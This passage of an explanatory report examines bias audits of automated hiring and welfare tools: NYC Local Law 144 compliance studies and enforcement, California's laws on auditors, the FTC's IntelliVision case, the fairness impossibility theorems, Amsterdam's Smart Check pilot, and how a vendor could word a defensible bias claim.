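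For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, even if no employer uses the median as a threshold. Half of the warehouse applicants score 60 or more, so the median is about 60 and the published ratio would be about 0.67. Suppose an employer interviews only people who score above 80. If scores follow the bell curves used earlier, about 17 men and 3 women would qualify, a ratio of 0.18, but the published ratio would still be about 0.67.

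A vendor can pool records from several employers for a single audit. An employer can rely on that audit if it contributed its own records or had none to contribute. The city's official example is an audit of this kind.

That example also shows how a small group can be left out of the results. Of the 2,571 applicants it covers, 17 were Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selected seven of them. Their impact ratio, 0.79, is the only one below 0.8. The rules let an auditor omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These women make up 0.7%, so an auditor could omit them and publish a table with no ratio below 0.8. The exception has a statistical reason, since one more selection among the 17 would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But the auditor could still print the figure with a warning.

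Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 and keeps using the tool has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

### How many employers published an audit

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

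The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have put the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

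Some employers may have hidden bad results. In interviews for a companion study, several audit firms described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues explain that a lawyer might advise this because a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case much more expensive than the city's fines, which could in theory reach $547,500 a year. The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

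### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACLU, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although the law requires a yearly audit of any tool still in use.

Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The two results differ less than they seem to, because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to count it in the 53%. The second sample also covers another year.

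Missing data is a bigger obstacle to reading the results. In 83% of audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the people in the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how low each ratio could be if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group it described. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. An audit that reports 0.85 but leaves out half the applicants therefore hasn't shown that the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

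About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when an employer has too few real records. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the ratios calculated from them provide no evidence about the tool. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

An audit that pools data from several employers can hide how a tool works at any one of them. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses. The rules permit this, but a JetBlue applicant can't tell from such a report how JetBlue's own settings affect its applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't determine how much of an employer's own data its posted audit included.

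Auditors also differed on basic choices. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rules require. The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits, the date the employer began using the tool in 86%, or the auditor's name in a few.

### How the city checked

New York State's Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential problems. The department did not use the workbook it had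 for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although it could have.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced the overlapping HireVue ones, so it stands to gain if employers expect tougher enforcement.

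The department mostly waits for complaints, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post by an IT company. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaint line, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The line's operators told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The small number of complaints is weak support for that view, because the complaint line worked so badly and applicants often can't tell whether the law covers a tool.

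The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review published audits more closely, and check whether employers renew them each year. It declined to research why complaints are so rare, look for violations nobody has complained about, or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement as a result, but there is little evidence of it so far. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the Comptroller's audit to describe the state of enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how automated tools affect employees. The study could provide evidence for reform, but it doesn't require any employer to fix a tool.

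### California's rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that one, AB 1405, creates a state registry of these auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed a version of the bill under which auditors would enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and follow minimum standards when auditing under any state statute.

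The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, written before the bill passed, such an organisation could check whether a system complies with state law or assess it against an advanced safety standard. A check on a hiring tool could be the first kind, because California's discrimination rules cover automated hiring. But *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as a response to the dangers of the most powerful AI systems, and bias was not the main reason for it.

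Neither law requires an employer to commission a bias audit or to stop using a tool that does badly in one. Demand for audits has to come from other sources, such as the California rule that lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing. A registry with independence standards could help the warehouse vendor's customers rule out auditors with a conflict of interest. They would still have to read the report, since a registered auditor's findings can be correct but answer only a narrow question.

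New York required bias audits of hiring tools before it had settled who was competent to do them or what access auditors needed, while California is setting standards for auditors without requiring such audits.

### False assurance and the case for standards first

Critics fear that a weak audit is worse than none, because it makes an untested tool look safe. There is some evidence of this in New York. When the law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, which the law has never required. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had made sure its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown,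 and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

A company can also shape an audit before it begins. If its lawyers have already run privileged bias tests, it knows which jobs had poor results and can leave them out of the audit.

Many auditors would reply that these failures call for shared standards rather than fewer audits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Financial auditors, by contrast, judge a company's accounts against published rules and have to reach a conclusion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a similar approach for AI, in which the auditor checks whether the company has met criteria set in advance, and develops a set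 of criteria for Local Law 144. Wilson and colleagues likewise attribute much of their audit's success to pymetrics having already written down what it claimed to do.

Standards would make audits easier to compare and keep vendors from shopping so easily for a lenient auditor, but they can't make up for a badly chosen measure. New York specified a formula for the impact ratio, and an auditor who follows it exactly can still merge unrelated jobs and test a threshold nobody uses. Someone also has to enforce a standard, as the many ratios above 1 suggest. The case for setting standards first is therefore strong only if they cover the data and how the tool is actually used, as well as the arithmetic, and if somebody checks the reports.

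Gerchick and colleagues propose easier improvements that can be made before there is agreement on standards. Employers would have to file each audit with the enforcing agency before using the tool, and the agency would publish them all in one place. Auditors would report the selection rate of people whose race or sex is unknown. Employers would keep old audits online instead of replacing them at the same web address, as some do now.

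### Questions to ask about a published audit

A reader can ask the questions below about any audit, though some reports make the answers easier to find. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), which appears on Paramount's website, covers a New York audit of the pymetrics platform and has separate sections on the company's responsibilities, the auditor's independence and what was out of scope.

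1. Which version, job and threshold did the auditor test? If the employer uses a different threshold, the ratio may not apply to its applicants.
2. Whose applicants are in the data? In a pooled audit, look for the employer's own share. If the auditor used test data, find out who made it and how.
3. How many applicants have no recorded race or sex, and how low could the ratio be if they all belonged to the worst-treated group?
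4. Which groups are missing from the results? Look for age and disability as well as small racial groups.
5. Is any impact ratio above 1? If so, the auditor didn't divide by the highest group's rate, and the reader should recalculate the ratios from the selection rates.
6. Who chose the auditor, when did the auditor receive the fee, and could the company edit or block the report?
7. Did the auditor see only outputs, or also documents and code? Who picked the sample?
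8. If the tool "passed", what would have counted as a failure, and who decided that before the test?
9. Did anyone check whether high scores predict good work? An equal selection rate is no evidence that they do.
10. What did the company change after the audit, and did the auditor test the new version?
11. What did last year's audit find? If the employer has taken it down, an archived copy may show whether a low ratio disappeared because of a better tool or a different choice of data.

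## Whether an AI system can be fully unbiased

A careful audit report lists what the auditor didn't test, but an advertisement can omit this. IntelliVision, a Californian company, sells face recognition software that lets people unlock home security panels. From late 2018 to early 2024, it advertised on its website "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces".

### The IntelliVision case

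The Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, announced in December 2024, alleged that the company had no tests to support this promise. IntelliVision had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people, not millions, and had altered those pictures to make more. It had submitted its algorithms to the US standards agency NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST's public results showed that the error rates varied with sex and region of birth, so a buyer could have checked the advertisement against them.

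IntelliVision settled, and the FTC approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. The FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) sets out the terms. For 20 years, the company may not claim that its face recognition is accurate or free of bias unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. Qualified people must have done the testing objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. Each violation can cost up to $51,744. The order doesn't require equal error rates, so the company can keep selling software that works better for some groups as long as it doesn't claim otherwise.

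The case concerned deceptive advertising, so it did not depend on disparate impact, which the FTC has since stopped enforcing. The law firm Faegre Drinker predicted in *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) that the agency might lose interest in racial bias but would probably still pursue companies that call their face recognition error-free. The firm added that state attorneys general and private claimants could use the case as a model.

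Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair in January 2025, voted for the complaint but refused to define bias. He wrote that it could be defined by unequal error rates, but also by the developers' intentions, how hard they tried to avoid disparities, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference. In his view, a company that uses the word without defining it must be able to support every reasonable interpretation. That standard is hard to meet for a claim of "zero bias" because some reasonable interpretations contradict one another.

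### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a welfare agency's software flags claims for investigation, and 1,000 people in each of two groups apply. The agency wants a flag to mean the same thing in both groups, so 70% of the flagged claims in each group should contain a serious mistake. This percentage is the software's precision. The agency also wants the software to flag 70% of the claims that contain a serious mistake in each group.

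| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Faulty claims flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Sound claims flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Precision | 350 of 500, or 70% | 140 of 200, or 70% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500, or 30% | 60 of 800, or 7.5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with sound claims whom the software flags. An honest applicant in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B. The two base rates and the agency's two requirements make this difference unavoidable, even though nobody designed the software to produce it.

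*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the general formula. In it, p is a group's base rate and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of faulty claims that the software misses.

1. The software correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group.
2. For each correct flag, there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision false ones. At a precision of 70%, that is three false flags for every seven correct ones.
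3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the whole group that the software wrongly flags.
4. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group with sound claims, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − FNR)

For group A, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.429 × 0.7, or 30%. For group B, p ÷ (1 − p) is 0.25 instead of 1, so the false positive rate is 7.5%. If the base rates differ and the software wrongly flags some people, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too.

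A designer can choose which measure of accuracy to let differ between groups. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS, the risk score for Florida defendants, had equal false positive rates and equal precision across races, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again, compared with the 28% it actually missed. She suggests that letting precision differ may be better in some cases. A designer could do this by setting a separate cutoff for each race, but in the United States that could lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

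*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that don't need a cutoff. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration: of the people in each group who get a score of 30%, for example, 30% should turn out to have the predicted outcome. The second is that the average score for people who have the outcome should be the same in both groups. The third is that the average score for people who don't have the outcome should also be the same in both groups.

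If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. The average is also a mixture of x and y, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p ÷ (1 − p) = y ÷ (1 − x).

If a risk score is calibrated within a group, 30% of the members who score 0.3 have the predicted outcome, and the same holds for every other score. The group's average score then equals its base rate p, the share of members who have the outcome. This gives the equation px + (1 − p)y = p, where x is the average score of members who have the outcome and y is the average score of those who don't. If x is 0.6 and y is 0.2, the base rate must be one third. Two groups with different base rates therefore can't have the same x and y unless x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score is always right.

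The conditions can therefore all be met only when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even with equal base rates, the only easy way to meet them may be useless, such as giving everyone the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the result holds however the scores are produced, so a panel of human experts faces the same conflict.

A newer theorem applies even when base rates are equal. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite checklist of fairness measures can certify a system as fair if the groups' data differ at all. Each measure compares one average, such as the share of each group selected, and two groups can match on every average an auditor checks but differ on another. The theorem treats any difference in the data as possible unfairness, which is much broader than discrimination law, so an employer needn't worry about most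 of the measures it could fail. But an auditor still can't conclude that a system is unbiased because it passed every test.

Smola and Smola also examine processing the inputs to remove information about people's groups. When base rates differ between groups, inputs that contain no information about group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also contain no information about the outcome. Removing only part of the group information leaves a usable model, but the larger the difference in base rates, the more fairness the designer must give up to keep the same predictive power.

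### How much room the theorems leave

Exact equality is an odd requirement for a system that makes thousands of imperfect decisions. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examine what becomes possible if the measures only have to be close between groups. Suppose 40% of one group's claims are faulty and 30% of another's, and the software finds 70% of the faulty claims in each. If precision is 70% for both groups, the false positive rates are 20% and 12.9%. If precision is 72% for the first group and 68% for the second, the false positive rates are 18.1% and 14.1%, so no measure differs by more than about 4 points between the groups.

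Bell and colleagues counted such combinations by computer. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many that worked when the base rates were less than 20 points apart, especially when both were near 50%. This is consistent with the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero.

Results on real data were more mixed. When predicting who has a job in New York, Bell and colleagues could satisfy all three measures for men and women no matter how many people they selected. For one Ukrainian school exam, where the predicted outcome applied to 4% of female and 11% of male students, they found no selection that satisfied all three, although the base rates were only about 6 points apart. They also prove that splitting people by both race and sex never narrows the largest difference in base rates and can widen it, so the measures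 may be harder to satisfy for Black women and white men than for women and men.

The experiments searched for a fair set of people using the recorded outcomes, which a real model doesn't have when it makes its decision. This is a weakness for anyone building a model, because a fair set may exist even if no model could find it from the available inputs.

Another reply is that a system doesn't have to satisfy every measure, because the harm usually determines which one matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. For a medical screening test that leads to a second look, the worst mistake is missing someone, so equal false negative rates may matter most. For a decision to detain someone, equal false positive rates protect people who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs a calibrated score. By the same reasoning,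 the warehouse tool should pass equal shares of capable women and capable men, since a capable applicant it rejects loses a job.

This is the best practical answer to the theorems, but it replaces "unbiased" with a narrower claim. It also assumes that people agree on the harm. An honest benefit claimant and an official responsible for public money can reasonably choose different measures for the same software.

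Base rates can also change in response to the software. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that if people decide whether to follow the rules partly because of how the classifier's decisions will affect them, a designer can sometimes bring the groups' base rates together by adjusting rewards. But if following the rules is consistently harder for one group, the designer has to offer that group higher rewards. An employer or a welfare agency would probably struggle to defend unequal rewards in court.

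### What the formulas take for granted

The theorems assume the recorded outcome is accurate. The COMPAS data, however, recorded arrests rather than crimes, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the defendants counted as not reoffending may have reoffended without being caught, and an auditor can't tell how many.

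Adjusting the records can make bias harder to see. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the usual measures, but when the researchers repeated the measurement with data from an experiment on hiring discrimination, they found an absolute disparity of about 10%.

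Some legal questions about bias also cannot be settled by a formula. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that European courts deliberately decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and what evidence counts. A vendor that builds one threshold into its software makes part of the decision that belongs to the judge. They acknowledge that this flexibility lets a company pick whichever metric makes its system look best. They therefore want courts to have a standard set of statistics but still judge each case individually.

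The statistic they propose, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant way. In the warehouse example, women are 60% of those rejected and 40% of those who pass. Suppose that 80 of the men and 40 of the women have a forklift certificate, and the tool passes 70% of people with the certificate and 20% of people without it, whatever their sex. Among certificate holders, women are a third of those rejected and a third of those who pass. Among the rest, they are three quarters of both, so the disparity disappears when people are compared with others of the same certificate status.

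Whether a comparison of men's and women's rejection rates should adjust for forklift certificates depends on whether a supervisor needs to drive a forklift. If not, the certificate is just how the tool rejects women. Software can quickly calculate the statistic with and without the adjustment, but a court has to decide which version to use.

### Amsterdam's attempt

Amsterdam followed good practice more closely than most organisations. Its system, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which new welfare applications go to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more mistakes and save €2.4 million a year.

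The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes MIT Technology Review's joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to its inputs. The model used 15 inputs, which did not include sex, nationality, age or postcode. The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved.

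Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. But in March 2022 the Council asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations, which caused problems later. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

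Before letting the model affect anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators check those it flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
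| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city had chosen the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

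The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. Among the cases that deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the cases that didn't, they did the reverse. After retraining, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags.

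The correction widened two gaps that the city's chosen measure didn't capture. One was the gap in the table's last row, and the other was an existing gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not examined. The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a poor model can sometimes improve on several, so Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another is stronger than the theorems support.

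The City of Amsterdam had a better case for going ahead with its pilot than most deployers ever have. It described the pilot in a public register of algorithms and listed "equivalence" among the pilot's advantages, citing the bias analysis.

### What happened in the pilot

Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, although the city had planned to start in March. The two published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model.

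Both agree that the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. They also agree that it sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking the applications that needed investigating.

Flags increased because the model was trained mostly on suspicious cases, so it overestimated how many ordinary applicants were suspicious. A higher threshold would have helped. The cause of the reversed bias is less clear. The applicants may have changed, the reweighting may have overcorrected, or the reversal may be partly due to chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it wrongly flagged about 98 of them, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. On those assumptions, the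 pilot would have been too small to establish or rule out a bias against women.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, similarly said that the city could not be certain the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months of testing, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

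### What the failure proves

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the project could never have worked. Before the pilot, he warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off, and that fixing this could still disadvantage migrant women in certain postcodes. He also objects to judging people by the past behaviour of others, however accurate the model is. This objection applies equally to a model with no measurable disparity, so it can't be resolved by a bias test.

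Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, also finds the decision to stop difficult because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

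The evidence supports Berkers on the need for a comparison and de Zwart on the limits of engineering. Smart Check's failure shows that a thorough bias test on last year's applications can be a poor guide to bias in this year's. It doesn't prove that every welfare model will fail, especially since Smart Check's training data clearly didn't match its applicants. Smart Check was also no better than the caseworkers at finding mistakes, so the city had little reason to accept any risk of bias from it.

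### The comparison with human decisions

People also discriminate, often more than the software that might replace them. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) takes its benchmark for human employers from a review of 169 experiments with matched job applications, conducted in several countries between 2005 and 2020. Black applicants received positive responses 0.68 times as often as the applicants they were compared with, disabled applicants 0.59 times as often, and women 1.04 times as often. The choice of benchmark matters, since the large experiment on US companies described earlier gives a ratio of about 0.91 for Black applicants.

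Some of the recent résumé tests found no significant gap between names in language models' decisions. Given those human figures, this is a real argument for automation. But the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the experiments with employers measured who got a reply to a real application, while the tests of models mostly used simplified instructions.

A model is also easier to examine than a recruiter. An auditor can give it the same application twice with one detail changed, and repeat the test a thousand times. When the developer of the hospital software changed what the software predicts, most of the gap in active chronic illnesses between Black and white patients with equal scores disappeared in the developer's own data. A training course for doctors could not be expected to achieve that so quickly. Chouldechova, whose theorem critics of risk scores often cite, warns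 against abandoning data-driven tools over bad headlines, because a large literature finds them more accurate than professional judgement.

The advantage disappears if nobody runs the tests. Wachter and colleagues point out that a prejudiced person often gives the victim some sign, such as a remark, while people disadvantaged by an algorithm may never suspect it. One model can also repeat the same mistake at every employer that licenses it.

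Few studies directly compare the bias of AI systems with that of people, and not all of them find the AI less biased. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) analysed a working recruitment platform on which recruiters searched a database of CVs, used AI matching, or combined the two. The recruiters' own lists of candidates were fairer by gender than the lists from the AI alone, and more deliberation made them even fairer. A vendor that claims its tool is "less biased than humans" should therefore have to say which humans. The relevant comparison is usually with the people who currently make the decision at the organisation buying the tool, and Amsterdam showed that they can be tested.

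### Wording a vendor could defend

Calling an AI system "unbiased", "bias-free" or "fair" makes a claim about every group, every measure and every future applicant, which no test can support. A vendor can defend a statement about what it measured. The IntelliVision order is a good guide to the records the vendor needs to do so: the date, method and results of every test, the number and source of the people in the data, what the company knows about their demographics, and anything that calls the results into question.

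For the warehouse tool, with its threshold lowered to 50, the vendor might publish this:

> From January to June 2026, version 4.2 screened 2,000 applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs at three employers, using a passing score of 50. It passed 80% of the 1,000 men and 72% of the 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.90. The gap is 8 percentage points (95% range: 4 to 12), and we have not established its cause. Another 60 applicants did not state their sex and are not included. We have not tested for differences by disability, or by race and sex combined. These results do not apply to other jobs, passing scores or versions.

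A sales department will dislike most of that paragraph. Admitting that a gap remains is awkward and could help a rejected applicant's lawyer. But the admission also makes the rest believable, and a buyer can check every number against its own records.

Claims weaker than "unbiased" also need to be specific. A company can truthfully say its system was "tested for bias" even if it ran one poor test and ignored the result. A claim that a system "reduces bias by half" should state the starting point, the measure and the group, since halving a gap of 40 points still leaves a gap of 20. A claim that it "meets the four-fifths rule" should name the job and the threshold. If a vendor's only tests are under legal privilege, it may have to choose between using them to defend its advertising and keeping them confidential.

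A vendor's statement about bias also needs an expiry date. Amsterdam's claim of equivalence was based on a real analysis, but it no longer held after the first few months of live applications. A vendor should withdraw or update its statement whenever it changes the model or an employer's own figures no longer match the statement.
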